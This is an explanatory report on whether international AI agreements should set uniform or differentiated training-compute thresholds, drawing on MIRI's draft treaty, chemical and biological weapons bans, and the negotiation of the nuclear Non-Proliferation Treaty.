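# Uniform and differentiated safety thresholds in international agreements on advanced technology

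## What a safety threshold is, and how it can differ between states

A safety threshold is a stated level of a technology or activity at which an agreement's duties begin, or beyond which the agreement forbids the activity. Treaties on nuclear tests, warships, toxic chemicals and ozone-depleting gases all contain such levels, mostly as numbers in kilotons, tons or kilograms. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed numerical thresholds for artificial intelligence. Negotiators have to decide how high to set a threshold and whether to make it uniform or differentiated. A uniform threshold sets one level for all parties, while a differentiated threshold has levels, deadlines or duties that differ between parties or classes of parties.

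As of early December 2026, no international agreement binds states to a threshold for AI. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September. They also have an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained it in practical terms.

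### Ceilings and triggers

A ceiling is a threshold that no party may cross. For example, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union forbids underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. A trigger is a threshold that, when crossed, brings duties such as declaration, inspection or testing, but no ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses triggers in its safeguards, its system for accounting for nuclear material and inspecting it. Under the Agency's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a facility with up to five "effective kilograms" of material (a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment) can expect one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, inspectors may come more often.

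The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants the world to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted an illustrative treaty that sets both a ceiling and a trigger for AI. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers. The ceiling is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations used to train a model. The trigger is 10^22 FLOP. Between the two levels, developers would have to declare a training run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. European Union law already has a trigger, at 10^25 FLOP.

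People who discuss AI thresholds do not always mean both triggers and ceilings. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined a threshold for its respondents as a "predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary", which fits only triggers. It kept the term "red line" for capabilities that no mitigation makes acceptable. The difference matters because mistakes in setting them are not equally serious. A trigger set too low produces paperwork, while a ceiling set too low forbids harmless work and one set too high permits what the treaty is meant to prevent.

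### What can differ, and for whom

States' thresholds can differ most visibly in their level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. States can also have the same level but different deadlines. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, for example, gave many developing countries ten extra years. Inspection can differ too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but does not require this of the nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Some parties may also get help that others pay for, for example through the Montreal Protocol's fund.

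Finally, states can differ in how much say they have over later changes to a treaty. This difference is easy to miss because it has no effect on the day of signature. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the votes of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the Agency's governing board. A treaty can be uniform in one of these five respects and unequal in another, so calling it "equal" is not very informative without specifying in what respect.

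Agreements can also be compared by depth and breadth. Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties change what they would otherwise do, and breadth is how many of the states that matter to the problem take part. A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would have no depth even if every government joined, because nobody trains at that scale. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's largest training runs at roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Depth also varies between parties to the same agreement.

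### Why agreements would count FLOP

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP in a training run to the distance a car has travelled; the speed of the chips, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the speed of the car. Anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can therefore work out the total. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That implies a little under 10^15 operations a second for each chip, and at the same rate a thousand chips would finish in under twelve days. (Real training runs get less than full speed out of their chips and take longer.)

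Negotiators would like to limit capability, and FLOP is only a proxy for it. The main argument for the proxy is that developers can calculate FLOP from the training plan before training, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. By then, MIRI argues, containing it may be impossible. FLOP also helps with verification, the methods by which parties check that others keep to the agreement, because outsiders can check the figure by monitoring chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a small number of factories make virtually all advanced chips, so monitoring can start with those factories.

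Training compute predicts a model's capabilities only roughly. As compute grows, prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero at arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply. No theory identifies the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, and the range of proposed thresholds reflects this. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

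The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were divided on what role such thresholds should play, but they widely agreed that training compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. That view is compatible with a FLOP trigger but hard to reconcile with a FLOP ceiling. MIRI would answer that better measures of risk come too late. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can detect a dangerous capability early enough to act on it, which the survey did not settle.

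### Where the count goes wrong

Better algorithms are the largest problem, and the next two headings return to them. Another is training after the main run. Estimates usually cover only the final "pre-training" run, in which the model learns from a large and general body of data. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often using far less computing. According to *AI software progress*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines 38 tests into one scale of capability, scores GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. A limit on training compute set between the two models would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable GPT-5.

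Drafters can close this loophole. The EU's law counts compute used for later training and for generating synthetic data towards the total, and MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

Computing at the time of use is harder to include in a threshold. Many current models do better when they run for longer on a question, and a limit on training doesn't cover that extra computing. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. He suggests this may matter less if dangerous results require very large amounts of computing at use, because only big clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. That safeguard may weaken as computing becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, focusing mainly on computing at use, and finds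 an efficiency gain of 0.92 log points a year. At that rate, each unit of computing does about 2.5 times as much work on a fixed set of tasks as it did a year earlier.

### Equal text, unequal burden

Suppose a treaty caps every training run in every state at 10^24 FLOP. The leader, the state ahead in the technology race, now trains at 10^26 FLOP, so it has to cut its largest run by 99%. The follower, the state behind, trains at 10^23 FLOP, so it gives up nothing today and can still grow tenfold, but it loses the right to catch up. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* fits a growth rate of about 3.5-fold a year to the largest runs since 2012. A follower growing at that pace would reach the cap in under two years.

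The 99% makes the leader's sacrifice look bigger than it is. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted, capability rises with the logarithm of training computing:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training FLOP, b is the quality of the algorithms, and k averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. A hundredfold cut in F lowers C by 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 units. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so the leader's new models would be set back by about seventeen months of progress. The value of k is uncertain, and its range across the three families (0.12 to 0.20) gives a setback of twelve to twenty months.

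MIRI's draft would let people keep using models they trained before the agreement, including those above the ceiling. The leader would keep its 10^26 model, while the follower could never train one that large. The ceiling would therefore slow the leader but also preserve its lead, at least as long as algorithms don't improve. A treaty could instead require everyone to delete their large models, but Barnett doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

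Requiring equal proportional cuts does not remove the problem either. If each state had to cut its largest run by 99%, the leader would be limited to 10^24 and the follower to 10^21, a thousandth as much. The follower would understandably refuse, even though the proportional burden was the same.

### Threshold drift

A fixed compute cap becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the cap permits what would have required r^t times as much computing at the start. With r at 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits after two years what would initially have required 9 × 10^24 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same rate with hardware, saying that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Smaller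 and smaller clusters therefore become relevant to inspectors.

The threefold figure comes from work that Anson Ho and others published in 2024. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold in February 2026, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, using a method that follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

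| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | What a fixed cap is worth after two years | Time until a 10^24 cap permits what 10^26 bought at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3-fold | 9 times as much | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central value | 6-fold | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 100 times | 2 years |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | 60-fold | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

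The last column relates drift to the leader's burden. If Epoch AI's guess is right, within two years the leader would be training models as good as its pre-treaty ones while staying within the cap.

None of these rates deserves much confidence. Epoch AI itself describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and capability tests become outdated too quickly to show a long trend. The sixtyfold estimate is most relevant to a state worried about a small secret project, since such a project would copy the most efficient known training method. But that estimate depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

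A cap might also slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that pay off more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, replacing an older network design with the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, part of the apparent progress over time came from larger training runs, and a treaty that stopped runs from growing would stop that part too. The experiments ended at 10^18 FLOP, though, so any conclusion about 10^24 is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data is another source of gains. A cap on FLOP would not restrict improvements in data. The evidence does not support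 an estimate much more precise than "several-fold a year", but threefold is a reasonable low figure for planning.

A treaty can respond by restricting research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft does, or by lowering the threshold. Restricting research requires tracking what scientists work on, which Barnett expects to be difficult to verify across borders. If lowering the threshold requires every party's consent, any state that benefits from drift can block the change and leave the threshold less effective. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for the parties to review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, an annual review would have to cut the threshold by 90% each time to keep the same limit on capabilities.

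## The case for one limit that binds every state

The argument for a uniform threshold starts from how harm spreads. A superintelligent system that escaped human control in one country would endanger every other country, whereas a leak of poison gas mostly hurts people nearby. When one breach anywhere harms everyone, which economists call a weakest-link problem, a strict limit in most of the world gives little protection if a looser one applies somewhere else.

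For AI, a short formula captures the argument. Let L be the limit that binds a state (infinite for a state outside the agreement), and K the largest training run for which that state has the chips. The largest run anyone can make is then

E = max over all states of min(L, K)

Suppose thirty states accept a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs, and one state with plenty of chips has an exemption up to 10^26. The largest run possible under the agreement is then 10^26 FLOP, and a tighter ceiling for the other thirty would not lower it. But if the exempt state only has enough chips for 10^23, its exemption makes no difference until it has enough to exceed 10^24. So the case for giving every state the same limit rests partly on an expectation that chips will spread.

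The argument also weakens if each project carries only some chance of disaster. If twenty developers each ran an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. An agreement that stopped eighteen of them would cut the total to about 2%, even if the other two faced no limit. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic almost regardless of who builds it, so it takes little comfort in stopping only most developers. People who put the risk lower have more reason to tolerate exceptions.

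A single rule is also easier to check. An inspector who finds a forbidden computing cluster has found a violation, whoever owns it. If some states have a higher limit, the inspector must also work out whose training run it is. Companies can then move their work to wherever the limit is highest. A single limit is also consistent with the legal equality of states, on which the United Nations Charter rests. A government can defend a sacrifice at home more easily when every other government is making it too.

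### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set one rule for all its parties, including those whose armies already had chemical weapons. As NTI, a Washington security group, summarises it, no party may develop, produce, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, and each must destroy any it has. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States about 28,000, and both accepted the same final limit of zero as Iceland did.

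States with chemical weapons had several reasons to join the treaty. Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to stop production and cut their stocks, so neither expected to disarm alone. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for ratification. Foreign governments helped pay to destroy the stocks of poorer states. The reference page *Chemical Weapons Convention* puts their support for Russia at about $2 billion by 2004, and adds that the United States helped fund destruction in Albania and Libya. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

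The treaty also gave possessors ten years to destroy their stocks, until April 2007, with a single extension of up to five more. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline in 2012. The other parties could have declared them in violation, but they let the work continue under completion plans with extra reporting, and only Iran voted against. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years late. For a quarter of a century, some members still owned a weapon that the treaty banned for everyone. The other members tolerated this, probably because inspectors could watch the stocks shrink.

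According to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), the Chinese delegation complained in November that Japan had again missed its deadlines for clearing the chemical weapons it left in China.

The Arms Control Association counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt has long tied its accession to Israel's nuclear arsenal, so an inequality in nuclear weapons has kept it out of a treaty that applies the same chemical weapons ban to every party.

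The Chemical Weapons Convention has wide membership but weaker enforcement. Investigators concluded that Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined, and in 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights. They restored those rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, cannot investigate alleged use on its own initiative. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) notes that only member states can take decisive action and calls the growing number of allegations a great concern.

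The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states with chemical weapons will accept a uniform ban and eventually carry it out. It has a handful of holdouts and one proven user, which is a good record for nerve gas, but it has never had to prevent every breach. The same record could be a disaster for superintelligence if one breach is enough to cause it.

### The biological weapons ban and Soviet cheating

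The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is just as uniform. It forbids every party to develop or keep biological weapons. But it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but within about two years of signing it began to build a vast secret weapons programme under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. The treaty set the same limit for both countries, but in practice it produced a large difference between them that favoured the Soviet Union, which had cheated.

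The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is strong evidence that a uniform limit needs verification, but it is a weak argument for setting different limits for different states. If the treaty had allowed the great powers to keep biological weapons, the Soviet programme would have been legal, and the American one might have continued.

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the ban probably greatly reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs despite the Soviet violation, partly because scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be very certain which weapons states would have built without the ban.

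### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty that attempts to combine a uniform limit with very intrusive verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and the trigger of 10^22 FLOP to every party, including the United States and China. Under Article II, anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so no government can defend a breach by claiming harmless intentions.

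Article V requires each party to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects very few private individuals.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low, at a scale where models have so far seemed innocuous. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so they prefer to err on the low side. They also want a margin in case algorithms improve despite the draft's restrictions on research. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

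The cluster limit follows from the reporting threshold and the ban threshold. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic rate would reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily, but not the ban.

Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. At the same rate of work, 1,000 hidden chips could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, thirty times the ceiling. In practice, the largest cluster that a determined government could hide would set the loosest limit in the world. To address this, the draft adds other ways of catching cheats, including intelligence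 agencies, asylum for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Inspection would vary between sites. Article VII allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and replaces it with more automated checks. This should make the agreement easier to accept for governments with many such sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could hurt the agreement if others see this difference as unfair.

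MIRI bases its case for a worldwide limit on the weakest-link argument. It estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Both figures are rough guesses, but they explain why MIRI doesn't regard a deal between the two leading countries as enough.

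### States that stay outside

In the formula above, a state that refuses to sign has no L, so the draft targets K instead. Article VI presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-parties. This is plausible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Old chips also wear out, so a non-party's capacity should shrink over time unless it can build its own supply chain.

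MIRI has also proposed incentives to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services. Research restrictions would still apply to members' citizens abroad, so a scientist who moved to a non-member state to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

If all this fails, Article XII lets parties act against any state that appears to be building superintelligence, whether or not it signed. They would normally start with sanctions, but could use cyberattacks, seize chips or launch military strikes as a last resort. A state that withdraws must first surrender or disable its large clusters.

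MIRI argues that a single reckless outsider could make everyone else's sacrifice useless, but also that partial adoption can work. Both claims can be true as long as outsiders cannot get enough chips. MIRI admits that an outsider with better algorithms could eventually overcome the coalition's advantage in computing, though it expects this to take a poorly equipped state many years.

The enforcement plan fits less well with the legal case for uniformity. Under ordinary treaty law, states are equal partly because a treaty binds only those that consent to it, but the draft would enforce its limit on states that refused consent. Its supporters can reply that self-defence doesn't require the attacker's consent, but they would have to show that the danger is real and imminent.

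### Middle powers first

MIRI expects the United States and China to lead and others to follow. Under a separate proposal, middle powers, which have real economic weight but no prospect of winning an AI race, would bind themselves before either superpower agrees to anything. The argument is that these states lose however the race ends, because either superintelligence escapes control or one superpower gains a decisive advantage and everyone else must hope for good treatment.

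The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. As outsiders crossed stated red lines in AI research, members would move together from stronger export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence. The proposal leaves the technical limits to a verification scheme, such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, that any superpower could later join on the same terms as everyone else.

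At first, this agreement would require little change from its own members, because few of them train the largest models. Its force would come from the burden it places on outsiders. The Netherlands' membership alone would matter a great deal, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

Critics of the middle-power plan point out that Washington could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. They also doubt that sanctions would stop a government that believed it was two to five years from a decisive advantage. The plan's defenders suggest heavy penalties for defectors, and admit that the coalition would need leaders who take the danger very seriously. Forethought, a research group, instead recommends that middle powers secure access to frontier AI, build up complementary industries such as robots and semiconductors, and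 keep any nuclear deterrent they have. A government that follows this advice would be reluctant to cut trade with the country that supplies its AI. Enough governments would probably risk the middle-power plan only after a scare or very clear evidence of danger.

### Were chemical weapons simply easier to give up?

Trager questions whether the bans on chemical and biological weapons are a good precedent. He argues that they were an easier case because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had, which also made monitoring less essential. In his account, armies considered chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield than biological ones, so the chemical treaty got inspectors and the biological treaty did not. If he is right, the more states value a technology, the more verification a ban on it needs and the less willing they are to accept the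 ban.

The superpowers saw some value in chemical weapons, since they kept tens of thousands of tonnes of them, but they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that imposes a uniform ban on nuclear weapons.

MIRI replies that superintelligence, unlike a useful weapon, would destroy its owner too. A leader who believed that would see no value in building it. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders were not worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but hope they will change their minds.

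That reply applies better to superintelligence than to the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which would also forbid new models far short of superintelligence that companies, hospitals and armies want. States would keep their existing models but give up the next ones, and no treaty has yet imposed a uniform ban on something so widely useful. Trager's objection does not defeat the case for one limit, but it does mean that the chemical treaty is little evidence of whether states would accept one this low.

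### Who may change the limit

A fixed compute cap loosens as algorithms improve, so whoever can revise the cap controls how strict it stays. MIRI's draft divides that control very unevenly among states. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft's Executive Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately consisting of the U.S. and China".

The United States and China can each veto a lasting change to the thresholds, and together they can amend the treaty. Other parties may only make recommendations. Under Article IV, inspectors from both countries must approve in writing every training run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it takes place. A French laboratory would need American and Chinese permission, but France would have no say over an American or Chinese run. Transfers of chip-making equipment, even between members, need the consent of both countries. The technical body must report everything it learns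 to the American and Chinese governments, but not to other governments.

Short-notice inspections of suspected sites also require the council's consensus. Under the current draft, China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and so could the United States. Each would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at the other's declared facilities.

None of this follows from a uniform limit. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same FLOP numbers with a much broader system of control. It requires each party to report any run above the trigger within its jurisdiction to an international agency. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the run counts as approved.

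| | MIRI's November 2025 draft | Companion draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 seats, five of them for the Security Council's permanent members | 41 elected seats, some for states with large chemical industries |
| Short-notice inspection | Needs consensus of the council | Needs a majority of the council | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object |
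| Lasting change to the main limit | Either founding member can veto it | Needs a majority of the council | Any party can block an amendment |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All parties pay | All parties pay |

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies. They argue that no agreement would work without both countries and that a small council can respond faster to technical change. They leave room for more members and expect the seats to be negotiated. If Anyone Builds It presents its broader structure as suited to a world where many governments already recognise the danger, but allows that two leading states might start alone because they would give up less autonomy that way.

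The argument from power explains why the United States and China might sign, but it gives India, France or South Korea much less reason to. They would be accepting a permanent limit on their own AI while the two rivals decided whether to tighten, relax or lift it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gained nearly universal membership without giving any state that power over the others, though its central limit is zero and has never needed adjusting. An AI limit might need adjusting every year, and it would soon be out of date if every party could block a change, as under the convention. The companion draft's majority vote avoids giving a veto to either the two rivals or every party, but the United States and China would have to accept that other states could outvote them.

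## The case for two classes of states, as in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty

MIRI's draft would hold every state to the same limit but give two of them control over that limit. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, is more openly unequal. It forbids most of its members from having nuclear weapons and sets no limit on the arsenals of the other five. People who recommend it as a model for other technologies argue that powerful states will not give up a weapon they value, so a treaty can at best limit how many states have it.

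### What each class gives and gets

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a device. India exploded a device in 1974 but could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

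| Article | Five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them | May not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept safeguards at home | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III, on exports | May supply non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Same duty |
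| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to share its benefits | Same right and duty |
| VI | Duty to negotiate on disarmament | Same duty |

The ban on assistance in Article I covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the five nuclear-weapon states may assist one another. The United States may, for example, help Britain with a warhead design.

The non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for Articles IV and VI. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical target, so a breach is very hard to prove.

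Inspection rules differ just as much. A non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check that none is missing. A nuclear-weapon state instead makes a "voluntary offer", under which it lists civilian plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency picks some to inspect, and the state can take a plant off the list. These inspections verify little, because a nuclear-weapon state that turns its own uranium into bombs does not violate the treaty. The offers were meant to reassure West German and Japanese companies, which feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore promised to open their own plants too, except those that mattered to national security.

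### Why a ban for everyone was out of reach

The United States proposed a uniform ban in 1946. Under the plan that its delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would have owned or managed the world's uranium and every dangerous nuclear activity. Baruch drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which had concluded that inspection alone could not provide security while national rivals ran their own nuclear industries. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto.

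The plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed over who should act first. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. Trager notes that the Soviet Union also would not agree to strict monitoring and sanctions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Others also blame secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The Soviet suspicion was reasonable, because the United States would still have known how to build bombs after destroying its own, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned how.

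The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. After each of these tests, a uniform ban would have had to disarm one more government.

Even partial cuts proved too difficult. In 1964 American officials considered a 30% cut in both superpowers' missiles and bombers. A declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025), records that the military chiefs agreed this would benefit the United States, which was ahead. But the Soviet Union would have had to declare its forces and admit that it was behind. The agency then suggested a fixed number, about 700 American aircraft and missile launchers over three years, with "commensurate" Soviet cuts. The chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could meet its quota by scrapping obsolete weapons while the United States scrapped half of its Minuteman missiles, and the proposal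 was never presented to the Soviet Union.

### The bargain of 1965 to 1968

The superpowers found it easier to agree that no one else should have nuclear weapons. Their main dispute was about West Germany. The United States was promoting a "multilateral force", a NATO nuclear force that several allies would jointly own and crew. Its draft treaty of August 1965 therefore banned only transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. The Soviet Union also demanded a ban on indirect access through alliances. The final text forbids transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", and the multilateral force was never created.

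States without the bomb had their own demands. In November 1965, eight non-aligned countries got the UN General Assembly to set principles for the treaty, according to Shaker (2016), an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations. One principle called for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Egypt's delegate, Ismail Fahmy, had warned that many states would hesitate to sign a one-sided agreement. The resolution passed by 93 votes to none with five abstentions, partly because its wording was vague. Pakistan, which abstained, complained that the resolution merely postponed the difficult decisions.

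West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. But in 1966 American intelligence estimated that the country could produce enough material for a bomb within two years, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department briefing paper, thought that West Germany was reluctant to give up the option permanently without some progress towards German reunification. He wrote that most of the recent changes to the draft answered German requests. Washington also helped by interpreting the treaty to allow the United States to keep nuclear weapons in allied countries and a future European federation to inherit French or British ones.

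Several other allies were also reluctant, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) documents. Italian officials complained of permanent "second class" status, and their foreign minister suggested that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb only for a fixed period. The United States wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but at the request of Italy and West Germany it accepted a 25-year term with an option to extend. Japan objected that only non-nuclear states had to accept safeguards. Members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, wanted to keep their own inspectors, so Article III lets a group of states reach a joint agreement with the Agency.

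The superpowers' draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, and Mexico was the first government to propose a separate article on it. In May 1968 Mexico pressed for negotiations to halt the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. American officials replied that verifying this would mean standing guard over every weapon. The nuclear powers thus refused to accept supervision much more intrusive than the safeguards they wanted for others.

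In April 1968 P. N. Haksar, an adviser to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, drafted instructions for the Indian delegation at the UN. He wanted the same safeguards for every state, a halt to the superpowers' own build-up, and security assurances for all non-nuclear states, whether or not they signed (Haksar, 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*). India got little of what it had asked for. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1969). India, France and Brazil abstained, according to the IAEA.

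### Security guarantees

A state that gives up nuclear weapons while a rival keeps them needs some other protection. American allies could rely on American nuclear weapons, but West German officials worried that the new treaty might outlast the North Atlantic Treaty and leave them with neither a security guarantee nor nuclear weapons of their own. President Johnson responded by reaffirming America's alliances at the signing ceremony. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* recounts that West Germany signed in November 1969 under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, and attached a statement of its conditions. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan, which signed in 1970, did not ratify it until 1976.

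States outside the alliances got much weaker security assurances. American negotiators considered promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. Moscow would not accept a promise that protected West Germany, which hosted American warheads, and the American military chiefs feared it could set a precedent for more restrictions. The nuclear powers instead backed a Security Council resolution promising help to victims of nuclear aggression. This offered little protection to India, whose most likely nuclear attacker was China. Indira Gandhi told a Canadian diplomat that with China and Pakistan nearby, she had to keep her options open.

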